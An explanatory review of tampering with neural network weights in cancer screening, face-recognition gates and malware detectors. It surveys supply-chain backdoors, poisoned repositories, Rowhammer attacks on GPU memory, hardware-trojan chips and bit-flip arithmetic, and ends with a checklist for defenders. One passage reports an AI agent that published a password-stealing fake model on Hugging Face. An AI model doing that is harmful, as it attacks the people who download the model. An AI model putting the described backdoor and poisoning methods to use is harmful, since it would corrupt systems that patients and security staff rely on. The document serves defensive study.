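# Tampered neural network weights in medical diagnostics, access control and malware detection

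## What the weights decide in the three systems

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from stored numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such networks to look for cancer in X-ray images, border posts use them to compare faces with passport photos, and antivirus programs use them to detect malicious software (malware). Changing the weights can change the network's answers. An unauthorized change to the weights is tampering, whether it happens in a stored file, in a computer's memory or through retraining. Security researchers often cite medicine, access control and malware detection to explain why networks should be protected against tampering.

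### From stored numbers to an action

Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, starts from a single neuron, which is just a short formula. The neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with one more stored number (the bias), and outputs zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be −0.4 and the neuron would output zero. A network arranges many neurons in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has several layers between input and output. Biases work much like weights and are stored in the same file, so "weights" will refer to both.

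Nobody types these numbers in. Developers show the network examples with known answers, measure how far off its outputs are, shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeat. In symbols,

θ(new) = θ(old) − α∇C(θ(old))

where θ stands for all the weights, C for the measured error, ∇C for the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and α for the size of the step. The finished numbers work, but a person who looks at one of them usually cannot tell what it is for. Kissner made that point in 2019, and for large networks it mostly still holds.

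Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks, the smallest with 433 weights, to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Eight numbers describe each request, including the dose goals for the tumour and the dose limits for the jaw and spinal cord. The network turns them into one score. If the score is above the threshold, which is zero here, the request goes to a physicist; otherwise it goes to automated planning. In most systems the threshold is stored in ordinary program code or a settings file, outside the weights, so altering it would also change decisions but leave the network intact.

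### A scan, a face and a file

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when radiologists could add AI software to this routine. The software tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it shows an alert only if the radiologist reports nothing unusual. The alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it.

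Other programmes use the score differently. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software rated each woman's images from 1 to 10. Images rated 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those rated 10 went to two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which examinations that scored above a set value went to the consensus conference even when the radiologists had passed them. A woman whose score is wrongly low therefore misses a second reader in MASAI and a group discussion in ScreenTrustCAD, though at least one doctor still looks at her images in all of these programmes.

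IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, examines photographs of the back of the eye and either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends a new test in 12 months. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes its output as a medical diagnosis without human oversight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the output as a referral, because a specialist makes the final diagnosis, although no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The specialist can catch a mistaken referral, but not a missed case in a patient told to return in 12 months.

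Access control works by comparison. The obvious design would be a network with one output for "access" and another for "no access", but, as Kissner notes about iris scanners, the owner would then have to retrain it for every new person. Face recognition systems avoid this with an embedding, a list of numbers into which the network turns a photograph. In the system that Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, examined, a photograph enters as 76,800 numbers and leaves as 512. Training has pulled the embeddings of the same person close together and pushed those of different people apart. At a gate, the camera's picture yields one embedding, y₁, and the passport or staff photograph yields another, y₂. A common measure of how far apart they lie is

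distance = 1 − (y₁ · y₂) / (‖y₁‖ ‖y₂‖)

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, seen as arrows. If the distance falls below the threshold, the system declares a match and the gate opens. To enrol a new employee, the owner only adds a photograph to the database, and the weights stay as they are. The same weights therefore produce the embeddings for everyone who uses the gate.

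In Kissner's account, the iris scanner uses one network to extract features from the scanned iris and a stored one, and a second network to compare them and return the probability of a match. That probability must be above a threshold. A face system instead uses a distance, which must be below the threshold.

The malware detector in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) classifies PDF documents. Software first reduces each document to 135 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the number of embedded JavaScript objects (small programs inside the document). The classifier passes these features through three layers of 200 neurons each to produce two outputs, one for "malicious" and one for "not malicious". It has 107,400 weights. An antivirus program built around it would block the document or let it open, depending on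 which output is larger.

Kissner describes a detector that works on behaviour instead. A network that carries information from one step to the next classifies the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. In Kissner's example of intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, the neural network has a smaller role. It condenses 41 measurements of the traffic into 28, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) then classifies the traffic. Altered weights could still make that classification wrong, because the forest's only input is the network's output.

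### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a case the system should have flagged or accepted but did not, and a false positive is one it flagged or accepted wrongly.

| Decision | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Is there cancer in this scan? | A cancer goes unseen and treatment starts late | A healthy woman returns for tests, perhaps a biopsy |
| Is this the person in the photograph? | The gate refuses the rightful person | The gate admits a stranger |
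| Is this file malicious? | Malware runs | The computer blocks a legitimate program |

A false negative is usually the more dangerous error when a network checks scans or files, but at a gate the more dangerous error is a false positive, which specialists call a false acceptance. This depends on what the match is used for. Zehavi and colleagues also consider airport cameras that search for wanted people. A match there raises an alarm, so the dangerous error is a missed match, even though the network and its weights may be the same as at the gate.

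Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the AI software scored every mammogram from 0 to 100 and flagged an examination if its highest score reached a preset threshold of 40. Researchers had chosen 40 so that the software would clear healthy women about as often as the average radiologist does. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women. Moving a threshold shifts the results for everyone and tends to show up in the statistics, whereas a change to the weights can be much more selective.

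### What model integrity means

Model integrity means that the model in use is exactly the one that somebody tested and approved. It is different from accuracy, and a model can have either without the other. Nusrat and Nusrat give an example of an untampered model that is wrong. Suppose that in the training cases, every request that broke the dose limit for the jaw also broke a second limit. The network can then learn to check only the second limit. It passes every test drawn from similar cases but misses a patient whose plan is impossible because of the jaw limit alone. Zehavi and colleagues altered a face recognition network so that it failed on people they had chosen, while its accuracy on everyone else mostly fell by less than 0.05%. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of integrity.

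Integrity is also separate from secrecy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) places integrity beside confidentiality and availability, the other two aims of information security. A thief who copies a hospital's model breaks confidentiality but leaves the hospital's own copy unchanged. A clinic can run a model whose weights are public and still have the exact version it approved. Secrecy does help protect integrity indirectly, because some attacks, such as the one Costales and colleagues describe, require the attacker to know the weights first.

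Banerjee and Aarne define integrity more broadly, as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, and they include the training data. Suppose an attacker corrupts the training data to plant a backdoor, which leaves ordinary behaviour intact but produces a chosen error on chosen inputs. If the hospital then tests and approves that model, the deployed weights match the approved ones, so the model has integrity in the narrow sense even though it is compromised. Comparing weights can only show that nothing has changed since approval, so the approval itself must be reliable.

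Weights also change for legitimate reasons. *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique* (Hoque, Riya and Sun, 2023) points out that many models keep learning from new data, so a record of the old weights soon goes out of date. Whoever runs such a model has to approve each new version, or it becomes unclear which version is the approved one.

### How researchers use the three examples

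Kissner picks biometric scanners, intrusion detection and antivirus software because they have "obvious security implications". The case for integrity rests on a scenario in which an attacker cannot modify an iris scanner's program code but can write to its model file, because someone stored that file elsewhere with weaker protection. By altering the file, the attacker can make the scanner grant access to practically any eye, including a crude fake. Kissner advises defenders to treat the model file "like you would a database storing sensitive data, such as passwords". The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the careless storage, and Kissner says that the exercises use toy versions of real products.

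In *DeepiSign-G*, Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) cite the success of neural networks in "healthcare, autonomous transportation, and facial recognition" and the severe consequences of errors there. They describe a vendor who trains a model and a customer who runs it. Only the vendor should have the right to change the model, and the customer needs a way to confirm that nobody else has. They propose hiding a mark in the weights that breaks when the weights change. They tested it on networks for faces, everyday objects, traffic signs and film reviews, but not on any for healthcare.

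*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025), which proposes detecting altered models from a device's power consumption, makes the most explicit link to access control and malware. It considers an attacker who changes the model after it has reached a remote sensor, a wearable or a medical device. The attacker might want a particular wrong answer, "to bypass access controls", or a generally worse model, "to prevent detection of malicious behavior". Paul and Zuzak describe these as goals but did not demonstrate either attack on an access control system or a malware detector. Their opening experiment uses a network that classifies small photographs of everyday objects.

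Papers often use examples like these without testing them, and this isn't dishonest. A method that detects changed weights should work in much the same way whatever the weights are for, so there is little need to test it in a hospital. But the examples also imply that an attacker could change the weights in a real clinic or at a real gate and that harm would follow, which the experiments don't test.

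Other papers give further examples. Gongye, Li and colleagues name medical applications as a field where safety and reliability are paramount, and Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, describe an impostor at a border crossing. *TamperNN* (2019) cites self-driving cars, and Hoque and colleagues add power grids and water treatment. Most recently, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, extended the argument to AI agents that run commands on a user's computer, and concluded that weights "should be treated like code".

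### What the three systems share, and where they differ

In all three systems, software turns a score into an action, often with nobody checking the individual case, and a wrong action can do serious harm. Someone may also benefit from the error, as a malware author or an impostor at a gate would. The motive is less obvious in medical diagnostics. A patient gains nothing from a missed tumour, so the attacker would presumably be someone else, such as an extortionist or a person who wants to hurt a particular patient.

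The amount of human review varies widely. In the German study, radiologists read every mammogram, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged ones. Easy images take less time anyway, but the tag may also make radiologists less careful, in which case their review is less independent of the software than it appears. A retinal screening system gives its result without a physician at hand. Malware and intrusion detectors process too much data for people to check each item before the system acts.

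Some errors also take much longer to discover than others. A cancer that appears between screening rounds is called an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts those diagnosed up to two years after the last scheduled screening, so a miss can go unnoticed for that long. An employee refused at a gate will complain within a minute, while a stranger who is let in has good reason not to report the error. A user notices a blocked program at once, but intruders are on average inside a system for months before anyone discovers them, according to Costales and colleagues. In all three systems, the dangerous error tends to go unreported, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to detect tampering.

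### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An attacker has other ways to cause a wrong answer, and a check on the weights will miss most of them. The simplest is to change the network's input, for example by editing a scan or holding a printed photograph of someone else up to the camera. A subtler option is an adversarial example, an input with small, calculated changes that an intact network misclassifies. Zehavi and colleagues class such methods as inference-time attacks because they happen while the network is in use and leave the model unmodified. They add that many of the physical versions, such as stickers or special accessories, look too odd for a supervised place like a border crossing. An attacker who has altered the model doesn't need to wear or carry anything unusual.

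Attackers can also target the software around the network. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports an attack on the step that prepares images for the network. The attack succeeded against 81.56% of 320 mobile apps and required no knowledge of the model. *ShadowLogic* (2025) covers changes to the computational graph, the list of operations that determines how the computer combines the weights. Such changes can alter what the network computes even when every weight matches the approved copy.

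Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. According to PostQuantum's *AI Security*, the security firm JFrog reported about a hundred models with such code in February 2024. This code attacks the computer and may leave the network's answers correct. Bidzhiev and Namiot's *Attacks on machine learning models based on the PyTorch framework* examines malware that an attacker hides in the weight values themselves. The attacker uses the network to carry the malware and isn't trying to change the network's decisions. But hiding the malware changes the weights, so a comparison with the approved copy would expose it.

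## Finding out who could change the weights, and where

An organisation that runs a neural network rarely made all of it. One firm may have trained the original network, another adapted it and a third built the chip it runs on, and each of them had an opportunity to change the weights. The organisation's own staff, and anyone who steals their passwords, may also be able to change them. Assessing the risk of tampering therefore starts with tracing the model from training to use and identifying who can change its weights at each stage.

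### The supplier, the repository and the contractor

The supplier who trains a network controls its weights completely, so a dishonest supplier doesn't have to break into anything. The buyer has no earlier, clean version to compare with the delivered one. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested what such a supplier could do with a backbone, a large general-purpose image network that buyers adapt to their own tasks. They name medical research institutes among the possible victims because the attack relies on buyers with little expertise in machine learning.

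The buyer in this scenario adapts the backbone through visual prompt learning, which leaves all its weights as they are. The buyer trains a border of pixels, called a prompt, and software puts the same border around every image before it enters the network. A fixed list then translates the backbone's original categories into the buyer's. In symbols,

answer = h(f(g(x)))

where x is the image, g adds the border, f is the backbone and h is the translation. The supplier provides f and recommends h, and the buyer makes g. The backdoor in f has a trigger, a pattern in the input that activates it, which here is a small white square in the corner of the image. But the trigger only works once the buyer has added a trained border.

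Yang and colleagues tried this on photographs of animals and vehicles, on house numbers and on satellite images. After adaptation, the trigger made the networks put about 97 to 99% of images in the attacker's chosen category. Before adaptation, it worked on 0.10% of images, the same rate as with an untampered network. Two detection tools, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to flag any of the six backdoored networks. A third, MNTD, detected the two that shared one design but mostly missed the other four. Of three methods for removing backdoors, only one worked, and it cut accuracy on the buyer's task from 78% to 52%. Creating a backdoored network took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

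The supplier needs a rough idea of the buyer's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with a different collection of everyday photographs, it still worked 98% of the time. When they used faces instead, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but the adapted network classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly, so any buyer would have rejected it.

It is unclear how far the result applies to medicine. In one test, an untampered network adapted this way reached only 52% accuracy on images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, which would be too low for diagnosis. The backdoored version reached 91% because the attacker had already trained it on similar images, so a buyer comparing the two would probably have chosen it. However, its accuracy on the original task had dropped from 76% to 72%, which a buyer who knew the published figure could have noticed.

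A firm that builds diagnostic software would more likely fine-tune the backbone, changing its weights by training it further on the firm's own examples. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor, but the paper also presents a backdoor that surfaces only after the buyer has fine-tuned the whole network.

Many buyers download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, which holds more than three million, instead of dealing directly with a supplier. Replacing a well-known model there requires the owner's login, but anyone with an account can publish an altered copy. PoisonGPT, a language model altered to insert falsehoods, was uploaded as a demonstration and not as an attack, although AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as proof that this has already happened "in the wild".

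If the buyer hires a contractor for the fine-tuning, the contractor receives the weights and is expected to change them. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned training examples, less than 100 dollars and about an hour to make a code-writing model reliably produce code with a serious security hole. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones. Poisoning a network that reads scans may take a different number of examples, but a contractor has the same opportunity with any kind of model, and so does an outsider who can slip examples into the contractor's training data.

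### Storage, software builds and updates

Once the buyer has the model, it is stored as an ordinary file. Developers and system administrators can usually write to it, and so can anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. Automated build software then packages the model with the program that uses it, and whoever controls that software can swap one model file for another. Microsoft researchers who planted a backdoor in a language model by editing a few of its neurons named a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

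Some owners don't require a password. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser searched the internet for open container registries, which are servers that store packaged software ready to run. They found 8,817 that required no login, apparently in 2024, and the servers' responses suggested that 6,259 of these would also have accepted uploads. Oliveira and Fiser didn't upload anything, but another researcher had placed harmless packages in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries. Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries more closely and found 1,453 different AI models, some of which belonged to companies that sell face recognition and traffic surveillance to cities. Nearly half of the models were in ONNX, a common file format with no built-in signature to show who made the weights or whether anyone has changed them since.

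Oliveira and Fiser carried out the next steps, altering a model and putting it back, only in their own mock-up. They found no evidence that anyone had actually done this. Even so, their work is the most direct evidence that outsiders could have changed a face recognition company's models, and getting in would have required no special skill.

A vendor sends updated weights to thousands of gates or millions of antivirus installations from a few servers. An attacker who controls those servers and the vendor's signing key can reach every customer at once. If the product checks the signature on its program but loads the weights as plain data, the attacker doesn't need the key. That would repeat the weakness in Kissner's iris scanner, whose owner protected the program better than the model file. Customers expect an update to change the weights, so the change itself wouldn't make them suspicious.

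### The memory of the running machine

To run a network, a computer copies the network's weights from a file into memory. An attacker who changes the weights in memory leaves the file intact, so checking the file does not reveal the change. The change lasts only until the program reloads the model. Administrators and malware with administrator rights can write to this memory, but ordinary programs cannot, because the operating system confines each one to its own part of memory.

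Rowhammer can break that confinement. It is a fault in memory chips in which repeated access to some rows flips bits in nearby rows. An earlier attack, GPUHammer, used it to damage weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead targeted the tables that record which program may use which part of that memory. Their program started with ordinary rights but could eventually read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including other programs' data.

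They did this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a card found in workstations and rented out by cloud companies. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same card, and the card's error correction must be off. In the six sections of memory they tested, 34 bits flipped, and nine were suitable for the attack. Finding each usable bit took about three hours, but an attacker can do this in advance. Taking control then took less than 20 seconds.

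Lin and colleagues used this control to change one instruction in a mathematical library that Nvidia supplies for its GPUs. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. This was not weight tampering, because the weights did not change, but the same control would let an attacker rewrite them too. Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy because users cannot inspect the code on the GPU. However, staff would soon notice a diagnostic system that was wrong about nearly every scan. A selective change would be more dangerous, but they did not try one. They then took over the whole computer from the GPU.

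Switching on error correction stops the attack as Lin and colleagues carried it out. It also slows the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, and two cloud companies rented out such cards with error correction off by default. Attackers have defeated error correction in ordinary computer memory by flipping several bits at once, so it may not protect GPUs permanently either. Lin and colleagues observed no flips on two other Nvidia models, so they simulated them instead. They also left out large server GPUs with a different type of memory, on which nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer. The risk to a hospital depends mostly on whether other people can run programs on the GPU that processes its scans. They may be able to on a rented, shared card, but an attacker would first have to get malware onto a dedicated machine.

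### The chip

Cameras, wearables and other small devices often run neural networks on a custom chip because it uses less power than a general-purpose processor. The buyer sends the model to a hardware company, which builds it into the chip or writes software to load it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if that company, or the factory it uses, is dishonest.

Amgain and colleagues split their backdoor between the network's weights and the chip. Small changes to the weights make up to three neurons respond unusually strongly to a trigger. An extra circuit on the chip detects that response and raises the score of the category the attacker has chosen. Neither the altered weights nor the circuit causes an error alone. The researchers mention a system classifying a photograph of an unauthorized person as an authorized one, but they tested the attack on handwritten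 digits, traffic signs and everyday objects.

The trigger worked on 93 to 100% of images with the altered chip and on at most 0.6% without it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged none of the altered networks, and after several kinds of retraining and pruning the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time or more. The manufacturer needs only a small set of ordinary images to tune the attack, and customers often provide one so that the manufacturer can check the chip's performance.

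The extra circuit increased the chip's area by at most 0.1% and its power use by between almost nothing and 3.4%, depending on the design. These are estimates from chip design software, because Amgain and colleagues did not manufacture a chip. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide such small differences, and that a customer can rarely read the weights from a finished device. A circuit could also count how often the device has been used and stay inactive for months, well past the acceptance tests.

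The attack does not apply to ordinary processors or GPUs, so it matters little for antivirus software on a PC or a diagnostic system on a hospital server. A door camera with its own AI chip is a much more likely target. The camera's owner may be able to run the same model on an ordinary computer and compare the outputs, but these would differ only on images that contain the trigger, and the owner doesn't know what the trigger is.

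### What attackers have actually done

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone altering the weights of a deployed medical, access control or malware detection system to make it produce wrong decisions. There is also no sign that attackers have used the newest techniques elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Help Net Security also reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Microsoft's own technique. Amgain and colleagues concede that nobody has seen widespread incidents involving AI chips.

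However, attackers regularly hide ordinary malicious code in or beside model files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The program was stored after the end of the weights, in a part of the file which the software that loads the model does not read. The attackers later changed the template that prepares each conversation for the model, so that its replies began with a command for unpacking the program. Düzgün's tool could remove all of this without changing the weights.

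The biggest recent case involved a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for finding personal data in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. The malicious code was in a separate script that users had to run to start the model. It stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the saved settings of a file transfer program.

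In another case, the attackers used no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports the security firm JFrog's finding that an AI agent published a supposed language model on 24 November 2026 whose files contained a program for stealing passwords. A few hours later the same account published a second "model" that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

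These cases show that attackers use public repositories and that people download what they find there, but they provide little evidence of how common altered weights are. Düzgün's tool looks for hidden code, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would have passed the scan. A hospital that missed a cancer because of altered weights would probably blame the software's normal error rate, unless somebody had a reason to compare the weights. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that such tampering is rare than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. It is still some evidence, because security firms have examined many malicious repositories, and the attackers they caught wanted passwords, money or control of a computer.

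### How practical tampering is

The best argument for taking the threat seriously is that most of the necessary access already exists. Organisations build on models from strangers, and thousands of them have left registries open to the internet. Stolen passwords are common, and some malware in fake model repositories is designed to collect more. A developer who installs it could lose the login that protects the company's own models. The remaining work then takes fairly little money or time, judging by Paxton-Fear's 100 dollars and BadBone's 11.5 hours of computing.

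Sceptics can answer that an attacker with this much access usually has an easier way to get the same result. An extortionist with access to a hospital's server can encrypt the patient records. An impostor who can write to an access control system can add a photograph to the database without understanding the network. In a real case, the people behind the fake Privacy Filter wanted to get past Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The Hacker News reports that their malware obtained administrator rights and set Defender to ignore certain files.

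Google paid Lin and colleagues 600 dollars for the GPUBreach report, which also suggests that the people who would have to deal with such attacks aren't very worried. heise online's *GPUBreach* points out that reporting a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser can earn 43,000 dollars, and concludes that Google does not consider the danger particularly high. That may be right, but the flaws were in other companies' memory chips and drivers, and Google may pay less for those.

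The sceptics' argument is strong where the attacker wants a quick result on one machine, but weaker where the attacker wants to stay undetected or to reach many machines. An administrator can find an extra photograph in a database or an exception in an antivirus program, whereas few organisations look at their weights. A malware author who altered the weights at an antivirus company would not have to switch off protection on each victim's computer separately.

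On this evidence, an insider or someone with a stolen login is most likely to change the weights, probably through storage, the build pipeline or updates. A backdoor from an unknown supplier or repository is also plausible, particularly if the buyer has told the supplier what the model is for. Attacks through memory matter mainly where strangers share a GPU. The chip seems the least likely place to tamper, because the attacker has to work inside a hardware company or its factory and invest long before there is anything to gain.

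### A table to fill in

The middle columns of this table give typical answers. A buyer would fill in the last column with the names of the actual people and companies, and any gap there is worth investigating. The hash in the second row is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

| Stage | Who has access | What would reveal a change | Names in this system |
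|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier's staff; anyone who can add training data | No comparison, as there is no earlier approved copy; only independent tests, repeated after adaptation | |
| Public repository | The account's owner; anyone with the owner's login; impostors with similar names | A hash that the original developer published somewhere else | |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor; anyone who can add training data | Tests by someone other than the contractor; a repeat of the training from the same data | |
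| Storage and build pipeline | Developers, administrators, the cloud company; anyone with a stolen login | Comparison with the approved weights; records of who wrote to the file | |
| Updates | The vendor's release team; anyone who controls its servers or signing key | A signature that covers the weights; comparison and new tests after every update | |
| Memory | Administrators; malware with their rights; on some shared GPUs, other users | Comparison of the weights in memory, since the file stays intact; reports from error correction | |
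| Chip | The design company, the factory, the makers of the design software | Different answers from the chip and an ordinary computer, but only if a test image contains the trigger | |

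## How a changed weight changes the answer

Tampering can cause general damage, making a network worse for everyone, or it can plant a backdoor. The result depends largely on how much a weight changes and how well the attacker knows the network.

Much of the evidence comes from bit flips, in which one stored binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. An attacker who can write to the model file can do more, replacing any weight with any number. Experiments with single flips therefore show how much harm even the most limited attacker can do.

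### General damage and backdoors

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, define a backdoor by two conditions:

M′(x) = M(x)

M′(x + T) = y_T

Here M is the original network, M′ the altered one, x an ordinary input, T the trigger and y_T the answer the attacker wants. M′ must agree with M on x and give y_T on x + T, the same input with the trigger added. Adding T can mean painting over a few pixels in a picture or inserting a word into a text. A backdoor without a trigger replaces x + T with a set of chosen inputs, such as all photographs of one person. An attacker who wants only general damage breaks the first condition and doesn't try to meet the second.

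Real backdoors meet these conditions only approximately, so Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state them as probabilities:

Pr[M′(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε + c

Pr[M′(x + T) = y_T] ≥ 1 − ε′

The correct answer is y, and ε is a limit on the original network's error rate. The attacker may add errors up to c, which must be small enough for the user to overlook, and the trigger may fail with a probability of up to ε′. This version of the first condition is looser because the altered network may make different mistakes from the original, as long as it doesn't make many more.

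Garg and colleagues tested how small the changes can be. They retrained networks that sort photographs into ten categories to answer "dog" whenever an image contained the trigger, a blank square of 5 by 5 pixels. They kept every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. When no weight could change by more than 0.002, the smallest network answered "dog" for only 18% of the images with the trigger, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.5% to 86.8%. With a limit of 0.01, the trigger worked on 99.8% of images and accuracy fell only to 89.8%, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

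### What one bit is worth

The effect of a flip depends on how the computer stores the number. Many networks use 16-bit floating point, which splits a number into a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction m, called the mantissa:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30. The value becomes 1.5 × 2¹⁵, or 49,152.

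| Bit that flips in 0.75 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.7505 |
| Second-highest mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 49,152 |

In the 16-bit half-precision format, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so even a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Most weights in a network lie between −1 and 1, so this bit is normally 0 and a flip makes the weight larger in magnitude. In the 32-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.75 into about 2.55 × 10³⁸.

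Small devices, and increasingly large ones too, save memory by storing weights as 8-bit integers. This is called quantization. The eight bits stand for

q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

and the weight is q multiplied by a scale that many weights share. The integer 64 is 01000000. Flipping its top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64, while flipping its lowest bit gives 65. If the scale is 0.0117, 64 stands for a weight of 0.75, and the two flips turn it into −0.75 and 0.76.

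Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps. Developers commonly choose the scale so that the largest weight in a group is stored as 127 or −127. With that scale, one flip can change a weight by at most about the size of the largest weight in its group.

### From one weight to the final score

A tiny network shows what happens next. It has two inputs, two neurons and two output scores, and its answer is A or B, whichever scores higher. For the inputs 0.4 and 0.6, it calculates

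h₁ = max(0, 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

h₂ = max(0, −0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.6) = 0.4

score A = 0.2h₁ + 1.5h₂ = 0.72

score B = 0.5h₁ + 0.25h₂ = 0.40

and answers A. Now the top exponent bit of the weight 0.75 flips. The first neuron's output h₁ rises from 0.6 to about 19,661, score A becomes 3,933 and score B becomes 9,831. The network answers B.

The network will also answer B for almost any other input, because the second neuron's output is now too small to matter and the first neuron feeds more strongly into B than into A. The only exceptions are inputs whose first number is zero or negative. The answer in effect no longer depends on the input, so the network's accuracy falls to the share of cases in which B is right.

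If the weight had been −0.75, the flip would have made it −49,152. The sum would have been hugely negative, so the neuron would have output zero and the rest of the network would have run without its contribution, which is usually much less harmful.

With 8-bit weights, the worst flip turns 0.75 into −0.75. The first neuron's output falls to about zero, and the scores become 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The answer is still A, but the same flip might have changed the answer for an input closer to the border between A and B.

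### One flip against a whole network

Until 2019, researchers mostly regarded neural networks as tolerant of faults. One study had found that a network for classifying photographs lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors hit 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the worst case instead. They simulated single-bit flips in 19 image networks, testing every bit in the eight smallest and a selection of bits in the others.

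All 19 networks had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit cut accuracy by more than 90%. In a typical network, 40 to 50% of the weights had a bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than 10%. The share is about half perhaps because, as in the tiny network above, a huge positive weight sends a huge value to the next layer, while a huge negative one only makes a neuron output zero. When Hong and colleagues changed a digit-reading network so that its neurons could output negative numbers, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50 to 99%.

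In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) then caused such damage on a real graphics card, the same Nvidia model that GPUBreach later attacked. They found eight bits in its memory that Rowhammer could flip and tried four of them on five well-known image networks with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts for each combination of network and bit, flipping a bit in a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

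Two of the four bits coincided with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. They cut the networks' accuracy from between 57 and 80% to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. The paper describes these as drops of 56 to 80%, but those figures are percentage points. Each network lost more than 99% of its accuracy. The other two bits fell in the mantissa, where even the most damaging of 50 attempts lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

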